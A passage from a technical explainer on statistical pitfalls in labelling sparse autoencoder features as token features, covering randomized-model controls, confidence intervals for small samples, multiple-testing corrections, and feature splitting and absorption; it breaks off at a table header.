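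A ready-made autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups, and none of its features met the selection rule. The paper therefore attributes the 0.79 to fitting and scoring on the same examples. Its claim that completeness explains most of the difference is less well supported. The AUROC of 0.70 is uncertain by ±0.20, and the text classifier still reached about 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and words related to the answer's structure. Other differences in vocabulary, perhaps from the subject or difficulty of the problems, may matter too.

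The effect on a token score can be large. A feature that fires in all the high-reward answers and no others, for whatever reason, would predict a boxed answer with 99% precision. But 84% of all the answers have a box, so the lift would be only 1.18. Recall would be 59%. Before naming this feature after "boxed", a researcher should compare answers of similar length that all close their reasoning section, some with a box and some without. When testing other tokens, such as "therefore", all the answers compared should also have a box.

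### How many token features to expect anyway

An association can survive all these controls and still be unremarkable, because autoencoders produce many token features. For *Tokenized SAEs*, researchers ran each token through GPT-2 Small on its own, after the marker that opens every text. They found that 76% of the features in a public autoencoder for layer 8 responded to at least one token.

The 76% may include features that fire on more than one token. A feature for numbers in general, for example, would also respond to "24" shown alone. The tokens that activated a feature in isolation also didn't always predict its behavior. The top token matched for 39% of these features, and at least one token matched for 66%. *Tokenized SAEs* also notes that a feature may respond to a lone token, or fail to, because of the token's position.

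The researchers attribute the large number to an imbalance in the training data. An autoencoder learns from one vector at a time, and some short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as others. It can reduce its total error most by reproducing the vectors for those common sequences accurately. A token's vector can also stay similar despite the context before it. In every layer and model the researchers tested, over 20% of 128-token texts ended in a vector whose nearest single-token vector was that of their last token, ignoring differences in capitals and spaces. A feature devoted to a common token is therefore an efficient use of the autoencoder's capacity. Consistent with this, reconstruction error was lower for more common tokens.

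To test the idea, they gave the autoencoder a separate learned vector for each token, uₜ, and added it to the reconstruction:

x̂ = c + a₁d₁ + … + aₙdₙ + uₜ

The features no longer had to supply the part of the vector that depends on the token alone. In these autoencoders, fewer than 5% of features activated on any single token. The token features mostly disappeared after this change, which supports the explanation. In a blind rating of features from one common design, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, but the researchers rated only 20 features from each autoencoder.

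### Autoencoders trained on random models

If token features come largely from the data, they should appear even in a model that has learned nothing. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found them in a model with shuffled weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the test to models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained Pythia models with three random versions: one with the weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, one that kept the trained token embeddings and randomized everything else, and the model before training. They asked a language model to explain 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations. Features from random weights scored relatively low in the smallest models, but in the largest, the scores for trained and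 random models overlapped.

To measure how far a feature depended on particular tokens, Heap and colleagues used entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. The entropy H is zero if all the activation falls on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Features in random models generally had lower entropy than those in trained models, so they were more token-specific. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, while features in the random models didn't become more complex in later layers. Like the other list scores, entropy can miss weak firings.

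Random weights can preserve token features because they transform every occurrence of a token the same way. If the vectors entering a layer are sums of a few directions out of many, multiplying them by a random matrix gives sums of a few new directions, with the same pattern of activity. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activity sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. When they gave each occurrence of a token its own random vector, entropy was high throughout and the explanations scored close to chance, which supports the role of consistent embeddings.

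To apply this control, a researcher who has found a "24" feature can train the same kind of autoencoder on a randomized copy of the model and repeat the search. If the copy yields as many token features with equally high precision, finding one in the trained model is no evidence that training produced it. Keeping the trained embeddings in the copy tests more specifically whether the later layers need any learned structure to produce the feature.

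The control can't show that the label is wrong. A feature that fires on every "24" and nothing else tracks the token equally well in the trained and randomized models, and a monitor for "24" in the input could use either. Heap and colleagues stress that the control also doesn't rule out an autoencoder finding more in a trained model. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found little similarity between the features of trained models and randomized copies, even at the same layer. A trained model and its randomized copy can therefore have similar numbers of token features but very different features overall.

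Randomizing the autoencoder instead of the model tests how much the results depend on the directions the autoencoder learns. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose decoders stayed wholly or partly frozen at random directions. The best frozen versions were only about 1% to 5% worse at finding features that predict known properties and at making targeted changes to the model's output, although they reconstructed the model's activity 12% to 13% less well. So a feature's ability to predict the presence of "24" isn't strong evidence that the model uses that feature's direction.

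Neither kind of randomization shows what the trained model does with a feature. Bricken and colleagues point out that an autoencoder trained on a layer's activity is given no information about how the rest of the model uses that activity. If a feature's effect on the output matches the text it fires on, the match must therefore come from the model. Ablation can test for such a match.

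## Few examples and many candidate features

The comparisons in the previous section work only if the feature has fired in many different documents, but many features fire rarely. A feature that has fired in only one or two documents can easily get a perfect score by luck, and a researcher who searches thousands of features for the best score is likely to pick one of these.

### One document, one observation

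Suppose a feature fires 40 times, always on "24", and all 40 firings are in the same railway timetable. Its precision is 100%, but it might be responding to departure times or to numbers in the second column. Because the firings share a subject and a layout, whatever caused the first one probably caused the other 39 too, so the timetable counts as one observation about how the feature responds to "24" in text generally.

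Statisticians call the mistake of counting it as 40 pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a measure of its size from survey sampling, Kish's design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of firings per document and ρ is the correlation between results from the same document. Dividing the number of firings by DEFF gives the equivalent number of independent observations. If ρ is 1, the 40 firings count as one observation. Even if ρ is 0.5, they count as about two.

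Scoring by document makes the problem worse. If the researcher records only whether the feature fired in a document and whether the document contains the token, a feature that fires in a single document has 100% precision for every token in that document. If the document has 300 distinct tokens, the feature has 300 candidate labels with 100% precision. Ranking them by lift puts the rarest first, so the top label could be a misspelling or a street name. If that token occurs in no other document, recall is also 100%.

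### What a perfect score establishes

A confidence interval gives the range of true precisions reasonably compatible with the observed result. The usual formula is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed precision and n is the number of observations. It is useless for perfect scores, because one match out of one gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that it is also erratic in large samples. When the true proportion is 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% with 592.

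The Wilson interval behaves much better. For X matches in n observations, with z = 1.96, it is

(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

For a perfect score, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + 3.84).

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the precision L at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. For a perfect score on n examples, Lⁿ = 0.025, so L is the nth root of 0.025.

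| Result | Wilson lower bound | Clopper-Pearson lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 21% | 2.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 44% | 29% |
| 5 of 5 | 57% | 48% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% | 69% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% | 83% |
| 40 of 40 | 91% | 91% |

(These are the lower ends of two-sided intervals. The bound of 86% given earlier for 20 random firings was one-sided, which makes it slightly higher.)

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one for samples of 40 or fewer, and call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative". Their advice suits someone who will report an interval whatever the result. But a researcher screening features mostly looks at perfect scores, and for these the Wilson lower bound is too high in tiny samples. A feature with a true precision of 20% would score 1 of 1 a fifth of the time, and each time the Wilson lower bound would be 21%, above the true value. Clopper-Pearson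 is safer below about ten observations, and above that the choice hardly matters.

Both intervals assume independent data, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out, so neither accounts for dependence between firings from the same document. For the timetable feature, counting each firing separately (40 of 40) gives a lower bound of 91%, while counting the document once (1 of 1) gives 21% or 2.5%, depending on the interval.

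### Counting by document

One way to get independent observations is to pick one firing at random from each document in which the feature fires, and check whether it is on the token. The sample size for the Clopper-Pearson interval is then the number of documents. This measures precision averaged over documents, so a long document counts no more than a short one.

The difference can be large, as this invented example shows.

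| Document | Firings | On "24" |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | 40 | 40 |
| News story | 4 | 2 |
| Recipe | 3 | 1 |
| Football report | 2 | 0 |
| Email | 1 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 44 |

Pooled precision is 88% (44 of 50), with a Wilson interval of 76% to 94%. The average precision per document is only 57%.

Recomputing the score with one document left out at a time shows that the 88% depends on the timetable. Pooled precision falls to 40% without it, but stays between 88% and 92% when any other document is left out. This check takes seconds and is worth running on every reported score, because a single document that changes the conclusion is easy to miss in a pooled score.

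The same idea gives an interval when the researcher resamples whole documents. The researcher draws five documents at random from the five, allowing repeats, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recomputes the pooled precision for thousands of such draws and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Here it runs from about 25% to 98%, mainly because a third of the draws don't include the timetable.

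Resampling is also unreliable when the feature fires in only a few documents. If it has 100% precision in all three documents where it fires, every draw that includes any of them also gives 100%, so the interval has no width. For perfect scores, Clopper-Pearson on the number of documents is a better choice. More generally, methods that estimate error from differences between groups need a fair number of groups. *GYROval* cites a threshold of about 50 groups, below which the usual formulas tend to understate the error. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

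Counting documents helps only if the documents are separate. If 30 websites reprint the same agency story, a feature that fires on it appears to have 30 independent matches. To find copies, a researcher can cut each document into overlapping runs of, say, eight tokens and treat two documents as duplicates when they share more than half of their runs. This check may miss timetables that share a template but list different times, so it helps to replace all numbers with a placeholder before comparing. The researcher then keeps one document from each group of duplicates, chosen without looking at the activations. If that discards too much text, the researcher can instead keep every copy but count and resample each group as one document.

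### What a search finds by chance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that predicted social emotions. A scan covers thousands of small volumes of tissue, and if researchers test each one without allowing for the number of tests, some will seem to respond by chance. The same problem arises when researchers test thousands of features in an autoencoder.

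Suppose a token occurs in 12% of documents, and an unrelated feature fires in three documents. The probability that all three contain the token is 0.12³, or about 0.0017. A perfect match therefore looks like strong evidence if the feature was chosen in advance, but if the autoencoder has 16,384 such features, about 28 of them will match perfectly by chance.

| Documents in which each feature fires | Chance of a perfect match | Expected perfect matches among 16,384 features |
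|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1,966 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 236 |
| 3 | 0.17% | 28 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.0003% | 0.05 |

This assumes that the researcher has a token in mind and looks for its features. Picking the best token for each feature produces many more chance matches. With 100 candidate tokens that each occur independently in 12% of documents, a feature that fires in three documents has a 16% chance of matching at least one token perfectly. About 2,600 of the 16,384 features would have a perfect match by chance. With 1,000 such tokens, the chance rises to 82%.

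Matching by position makes chance matches much less likely. If "24" fills one position in 1,000, the chance that three unrelated firings all land on it is one in a billion. But a feature that has fired only once still gets a perfect label, because its one firing is always on some token.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 16,384 features and a 5% level, each feature would need a p-value below about 0.000003, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least that good by chance. Even a feature that matched the 12% token in every document would need at least six documents to pass. The correction limits the chance of any false discovery to 5%, which is stricter than a screening step usually needs.

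The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false discoveries instead. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m

where p₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest p-value and q is the acceptable share of false discoveries. The procedure accepts the k features with the smallest p-values. In the example, with q at 5%, it would accept three-out-of-three matches only if at least 567 features had p-values that low. Chance alone would produce about 28 of those, which is 5% of 567. So whether the procedure accepts a feature depends partly on how many others did well.

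The count m has to include everything the researcher tried. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to all the comparisons it runs, not just those the user reports. If a search covers tokens as well as features, m is the number of feature-token pairs, which is about 164 million for 16,384 features and 10,000 tokens.

Choosing the wrong unit can also make a correction seem to support more than it does. Cho and colleagues report that, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, deleting token features lowered the model's score for their tokens in 178 of 208 layer conditions. Each test covered a whole layer of one model and autoencoder, so the correction doesn't control the share of false discoveries among individual features.

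The number of shuffled references limits how small a p-value can be. With 500 shuffles, the minimum is 1/501, or about 0.002, which is far too large to remain significant after correcting for thousands of tests unless hundreds of features reach it. Comparing totals takes less computation. If 300 features match a token perfectly with the real pairings and an average of 28 do with the shuffled ones, then roughly 9% of the 300 are probably coincidences.

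Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses artificial competitors called knockoffs. For each feature, the method generates a copy that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no additional information about the outcome. It then trains a classifier on the features and copies together and computes

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the classifier's weight on feature j and β̃ⱼ is its weight on the copy. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of features that lose by a given margin estimates how many of the winners are false. On 4,096 sentences from film reviews, with a target of 10% false discoveries, the method kept 129 of 512 features as informative about whether a review was positive.

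Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't show this. A feature can fail the test because it overlaps with one the classifier already uses, or because there is too little data. The 10% is an average over repeated studies, not an upper limit for these 129 features, and it depends on how well a bell-shaped distribution approximates activations that are often zero.

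The method is poorly suited to token features because it considered only the 512 features, out of 32,768, with the highest average activation. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this filter may miss rare but important features. It would probably have excluded a feature for "24".

### Why the best score falls on new text

Even when the chosen feature really does track the token, its score will usually be lower on new text. The best of many measured scores tends to belong to a feature that is both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that repeatedly keep the best-measured change to themselves, gives a formula for the effect. Leaving out a term for errors that all candidates share, the expected overstatement is

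(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The factor κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of candidates. It is about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 4.0 for 16,384.

Suppose measured precision averages 20% across features, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and half of the variance is noise. The best of 100 features would then have a measured precision of about 45% and an expected precision of about 33% on new text. For the best of 16,384 features, these figures would be about 60% and 40%. If only a tenth of the variance were noise, the drop for the best of 16,384 would be 4 points instead of 20.

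Even a researcher who tests only one feature will overstate its effect on average if they report it only when the result looks good. In the paper's example, a single harmful change has a true effect of −e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. When the measurement is positive, it overstates the true effect by an average of 1.53e.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, found that estimates overstate the winner's performance most when samples are small, measurements are noisy and the options perform similarly. Under these conditions, some statistical corrections went too far and underestimated the winner. When one option was clearly ahead, the uncorrected estimate was often the most accurate, because correcting it or splitting the sample added more error than it removed.

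The bias is small in one example, from Ma and colleagues. They inserted each feature's tokens into other text in eight ways and kept the strongest effect. They used 500 texts with the insertions and 500 without, so each effect, measured in standard deviations, has a standard error of about 0.06. Even if all eight methods worked equally well, keeping the strongest effect would add only about 0.09 on average. The average effects in their main experiments were between 0.52 and 1.47, so this selection can't account for them.

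For most token searches, the simplest remedy is to confirm the result on held-out data. Luck in the documents used to choose a feature can't raise its score on the held-out ones, so the estimate needs no correction for the size of the search. If the 28 chance matches from the earlier example each fired in three new documents, on average 0.05 of them would match perfectly again. A correction is needed again if the researcher tries another feature on the same held-out documents each time one fails.

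Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, combine both safeguards. They chose features on 7,063 prompts, applying the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each task, and took every estimate from another 1,755 prompts. Splitting the data this way left fewer prompts for estimation, and once they had grouped the second set by task, answer and prompt length, no group contained more than eleven prompts.

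New text from a different source is a harder test. Ma and colleagues selected 100 reasoning features on each of two datasets, for six combinations of model and layer. The two selections shared between 11 features and the 32 mentioned earlier. Chance would give fewer than one, so the selections agree to some extent. The datasets also cover different subjects, so noise isn't the only reason for the differences.

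### Minimum counts in published work

Many studies avoid tiny samples by ignoring rare items. Ma and colleagues required at least five occurrences of a single token, three of a pair and two of a triple. They state the minimum for single tokens only in an appendix.

These minimums count occurrences rather than documents, so all five could be in one text. They are also lowest for the longest sequences. Long sequences rarely repeat, so a minimum of five would exclude most of them, but the lower minimum leaves the least evidence where coincidences are most likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is strongly active at 5% of positions chosen at random, and that 5,000 different three-token sequences occur exactly twice. By chance, about 12 of them would coincide with strong activations both times. Ma and colleagues kept the top ten such sequences for each feature, so coincidences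 could fill the whole list. The expected number is 0.6 among 5,000 two-token sequences that occur three times, and below 0.002 among 5,000 single tokens that occur five times.

The low minimums probably did little harm in this study, because the researchers then inserted the sequences into other text. A coincidental sequence would usually fail to activate the feature there, which would make the feature look less dependent on tokens. Single tokens also mattered most in the one configuration for which the paper gives a breakdown, where placing them at the start of the text had the strongest effect for about 70% of features. A study that published the ranked sequences as labels without the insertion test would lack this check against coincidental sequences.

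### A minimum for token labels

A reasonable rule is to accept a token label only if the feature fires in at least ten held-out documents, after removing near-duplicates, and the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is above the claimed precision. Ten matches out of ten support a claim of 69%, and 19 out of 20 support 75%. To claim 90% precision, the researcher needs 36 matches in a row. A claim about recall separately requires at least ten documents that contain the token.

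Ten documents is a compromise, but it is enough to keep chance matches rare even in a very large search. With 16,384 features and 10,000 tokens that each occur in 12% of documents, chance would produce only about 0.1 feature-token pairs that match in all ten documents.

Rare tokens require large samples. If a token occurs in one document in 10,000, the researcher needs about 100,000 documents to find ten that contain it. If the feature fires on the token in only 40% of those, finding ten where it fires takes about 250,000 documents, or 125 million tokens at 500 tokens per document. Many token features are for fairly uncommon tokens. Cho and colleagues found that two thirds of theirs were for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th by frequency. As a rule of thumb, a word's share of a text is about 0.1 divided by its frequency rank. In a sample of 64,000 tokens, the 1,000th most common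 word would therefore occur about six times and the 10,000th less than once.

Measuring recall for a rare token takes less compute than measuring precision, because the researcher can search a large archive for documents that contain the token and run the model only on those. This doesn't work for precision, because documents chosen for the token leave out most of the places where the feature might fire on something else. If a feature fires in too few documents to test, the results should list it as untested. Counting it as a failure, or dropping it from the total, would make token features seem to exist mainly for common words.

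## When a feature fails to fire on its token

A feature can have high precision and still miss most occurrences of its token. Precision depends only on the positions where the feature fires. Recall, the share of the token's occurrences on which the feature fires, also depends on positions where it does not fire, and a researcher has to look for those separately. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues noted in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that even the more rigorous earlier studies had mostly measured precision alone.

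Low recall can come from a high threshold, a match rule that accepts spellings the feature doesn't respond to, or a feature that needs a particular context. A different feature may also fire on the missed occurrences. In that case the autoencoder still represents the token there, but a researcher who looks at only one feature won't see it.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a large autoencoder uses several features for a concept that a smaller one covers with a single feature. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a hundred or more features for "the". Chanin and colleagues found a simpler case in a Gemma Scope autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, where two features respond to tokens that begin with L. One fires on tokens with a lowercase "l", such as the "la" and "li" inside longer words, and the other fires on tokens with a capital, such as "LIFT" and "Louise".

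*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes the ideal case of several features replacing one. Each case is assigned to exactly one replacement. Each replacement has the same activation as the original feature on its own cases and zero elsewhere, and keeps the original decoder direction. Suppose the original had perfect precision and recall, and two replacements took 60% and 40% of the cases. Both would have perfect precision, but their recall would be only 60% and 40%.

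Splitting can mislead someone who expects one feature per concept, although Chanin and colleagues don't consider it a serious problem, because the separate features are easy to identify. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. A researcher who settled on the comma feature might conclude that the autoencoder represents punctuation poorly.

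### Feature absorption

Feature absorption causes less predictable failures. A general feature does not fire in certain cases because a more specific feature fires there and also carries the general feature's information.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They defined four properties and gave each a direction in a 50-dimensional space, with all four directions at right angles to each other. Property 0 was present in 25% of inputs, and each of the others in 5%. Every input was the sum of the directions of the properties present. They trained an autoencoder with four features on 100 million of these inputs. When the properties occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one feature for each, without errors.

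The researchers then made property 1 occur only with property 0, just as the word "short" always starts with S. Property 1 still occurred in 5% of inputs. This time, the feature for property 0 stopped firing whenever property 1 was present. The feature for property 1 fired correctly, but its decoder direction had become the sum of both properties' directions.

The table shows what the autoencoder gains from this arrangement.

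| Input | Share of inputs | Activations with separate features | Activations after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| General property only | 20% | general 1, specific 0 | general 1, specific 0 |
| Both properties | 5% | general 1, specific 1 | general 0, specific 1 |
| Average total activation | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both arrangements rebuild every input perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them, and it favors absorption. Chanin and colleagues also prove this for intermediate cases. If δ is the fraction of the general direction that the specific feature has taken over, the average total activation is

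p₁₀ + (2 − δ)p₁₁

where p₁₀ is the share of inputs with only the general property and p₁₁ the share with both. Any increase in δ lowers the total, so training pushes toward full absorption.

The proof allows the specific feature's decoder direction to grow longer as it takes on the second property. Many autoencoders fix the length of every direction at 1. In those, the specific feature would need an activation of √2, or about 1.41, and the average total would be 0.27, still below 0.30. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same preference for directions of fixed length. It also shows that the preference applies to TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring features at each position. Representing an input with one feature instead of two frees a slot for another feature.

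In the artificial data, the general feature has 100% precision and 80% recall. The inputs it misses all have property 1, and they would not appear in a list of the feature's firings.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of property 0 vary, the feature for property 0 often fired weakly if property 1 was also present. With both properties at strength 1, the feature's activation was 0.22 instead of 1, and it fell to zero when the strength of property 0 dropped to 0.75. Weak activations on the right token may therefore be a sign of absorption.

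### "Starts with S"

The same pattern appears in Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the same sentence for another word. For each letter, they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal vector whether the word starts with that letter. The weights of the probe for S give a direction for "starts with S", which they compared with the roughly 16,000 features of a layer-3 autoencoder. On average, 59 of those features were active at a time.

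Feature 6510 stood out as closest to the "starts with S" direction. It detected tokens that start with S with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fired on every S-word except " short", even though the probe could classify that token and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fired on that token instead.

This alone doesn't show absorption, because a feature for "short" would fire on "short" anyway. To find out which feature supplied the first letter, the researchers zeroed each feature in turn and measured the model's score for "S" minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. They then removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085's direction and repeated the test. Zeroing what was left no longer had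 a significant effect, so the model had been relying on that component.

The sizes are consistent with this. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on " short" as feature 6510 does on other S-words, so the two contribute similar amounts.

"Short" is an accurate token label for feature 1085, although it doesn't cover everything the feature does. In the cases that Chanin and colleagues describe, single-word features usually absorb broader ones, and the gaps appear in the broader features. A token feature can also have gaps if the autoencoder has more specific features for the same token. For example, a "24" feature might not fire on the "24" in "24 hours" because another feature responds to that phrase.

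Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every set of autoencoders they tested, including ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and they found more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their deliberately strict measure counts a case only if none of the main features fire and one other feature has a far larger ablation effect than the rest, so it misses partial absorption and absorption by several features together. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the first letter to the position where the model produces its answer.

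### Precision and recall depend on sparsity

Across the Gemma Scope autoencoders, first-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in sparser autoencoders, and low precision and high recall in denser ones. Average F1 was highest with 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best sparsity varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest autoencoders. No autoencoder's features matched the F1 of the probes.

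Reporting only precision tends to favor sparse autoencoders. Recall can also differ considerably between two studies of what looks like the same feature, just because their autoencoders keep different numbers of features active.

### Scoring a group of features

If several features share a token, their joint score is more informative than any single feature's score. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) builds the group one feature at a time. It starts with the feature that best predicts a token's first letter by itself and trains a classifier on it. It then adds the next most useful feature, retrains the classifier, and keeps the new feature only if F1 rises by more than 0.03.

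Chanin and colleagues introduced this threshold after looking at typical cases. For L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later feature raised it by less than 0.01. For N, no additional feature raised it by as much as 0.01. They report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 separates these cases well.

The method finds splits but will usually leave out absorbing features. Adding a "short" feature to a "starts with S" group recovers only one word and its variants, which hardly changes F1. Karvonen and colleagues therefore score absorption separately. For each token that the probe classifies correctly, they check whether the main group supplies the whole of the letter's component in the model's vector. If it doesn't, and other features supply some of it, the score is

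absorption = C_other / (C_other + C_main)

where C_main is the main group's contribution along the probe's direction and C_other is the contribution of the other features that point the same way. If the main group contributes 1 and the others 3, the score is 0.75. This covers partial and shared absorption, and it works in every layer because it doesn't require ablation.

However, the default settings count any number of other features, no matter how small their contributions. With thousands of features, slight accidental overlaps with the probe's direction could add up, so an average score of 0.2 doesn't mean that the main features failed to fire on 20% of tokens. The test also counts each token in the vocabulary once, whereas in ordinary text, missing a common word such as "short" would lower recall much more than missing a rare name.

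### Testing a feature on new examples

Group scoring requires a list of the cases that the features should cover. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* avoids the need for a list by generating new cases from the feature's own examples. The researchers collected 15 short passages on which a feature fired, mostly those where it fired most strongly, and had a language model write ten similar ones without giving it a description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

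In a test of a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million features, 82 of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or below, and 23 had 0.2 or below. Each feature's score is rough because it is based on only ten passages. Firing on five of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76. But if all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the passages were independent, only about two would score 0.5 or below by chance.

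A low score could also mean that the language model had written poor imitations. Human judges checked this by comparing 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which passages were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the features.

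Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. In a second comparison of seven autoencoder designs, sensitivity also fell in every design as the number of features grew. These averages leave out the features that failed the study's screening (51% in the 65,000-feature autoencoders and 79% in the largest ones) and may not hold for them.

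A feature can have high sensitivity but low recall for a token. If a feature fires on "24" only in clock times, the new passages will probably contain clock times too, so its sensitivity could be close to 100% even if its recall for "24" is 30%. When recall is low but sensitivity is high, the label is probably too broad. When both are low, the feature itself is unreliable.

### Losing the competition for a slot

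In TopK autoencoders, a feature can stop firing even when no more specific feature has taken over its role. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reworded texts on which features fired and checked whether the same features still fired. For rarer features in GPT-2, the share that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as k rose from 32 to 128. The autoencoder's width made almost no difference. Features just above the cutoff stopped firing in 94.1% of cases, and those furthest above it in 0.6%. A new training objective that helps features stay above their closest competitors raised the share of rarer features that stayed active by 8.83 points.

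The sensitivity study found the opposite trend, with higher sensitivity when more features were active. One possible reason is that it started mostly from strong activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any positive activation, and a larger k includes more weak activations. The study also has limited relevance to token features, because a reworded text may no longer contain the token, in which case the feature should not fire. "Rarer" here means firing on 0.5% to 5% of positions, which excludes a feature for a token that occurs once in 1,000.

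### Attempts to reduce absorption

The usual baseline is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested sets of features. The smallest set has to reconstruct the model's activity by itself, so a specific feature outside that set can't replace a general feature inside it on "short". In SAEBench's tests on Gemma 2 2B, this design had the least absorption at the usual levels of sparsity, though still some, and its score worsened only slightly as width increased. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports average absorption of 0.22 for Matryoshka autoencoders and 0.24 for its own design. *Tree SAE* (2026) also reports results close to Matryoshka's, and both much better than TopK's.

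Jin and colleagues add a penalty for spreading the same information over two features with similar decoder directions. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. Their theoretical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. Even where it holds, the penalty starts to oppose absorption only once enough of the general feature's activation has moved to the specific one. This threshold is about a tenth for their median pair, so the method may leave mild absorption in place.

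The largest reported reduction in absorption comes from Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, who replace single features with groups of six directions that switch on together. In GPT-2, the main features were effectively silent while others fired instead in 8.7% of first-letter cases, compared with 21.4% for the best conventional autoencoder. Across ten families of concepts, including numbers, average absorption was 23.9%, compared with 46.4%. But in the family test they scored each group of six as one unit and the other autoencoders' features individually, which probably favors their method. Its reconstruction and interpretability scores were also somewhat lower. The overall activation of a group for numbers shows only that some number is present, so identifying a specific number, such as 24, requires a classifier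 that reads the six values inside the group.

"Absorption" doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for specific concepts such as "apple" and "banana" that merge into a shared "fruit" direction. That would lower a token feature's precision rather than its recall. They calculate that merging becomes cheaper than using k separate features when the penalty per active feature exceeds

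α²k / (k − 1)

where α measures how much the specific concepts differ from the shared one. On synthetic data, the observed transition was within 15% of this value in all 30 settings they tested. With only one specific concept present, k is 1 and no penalty is high enough to favor merging. Features that depend only on the current token should therefore be fairly safe, since each position holds one token.

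### Finding out what happened at the misses

A researcher whose feature has high precision but low recall should start by listing the occurrences it missed and reading a few dozen from different documents. If the missed occurrences share a context or a spelling, the label is probably too broad. Recording the feature's value before any cutoff also helps. A value just below the cutoff suggests that other features had higher values or that the threshold is too high.

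The next step is to see which other features fire on the misses. They can be ranked by how often they fire on the misses minus how often they fire on the occurrences that the original feature fired on. The subtraction keeps features that fire almost everywhere from ranking at the top, and it favors features that stand in for the original, since these should fire mainly where the original does not.

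The researcher can then add the leading candidates one at a time and count the group as firing whenever any member does. In this invented example, the token "open", in any capitalization, occurs 1,000 times.

| Group | Occurrences caught | False firings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
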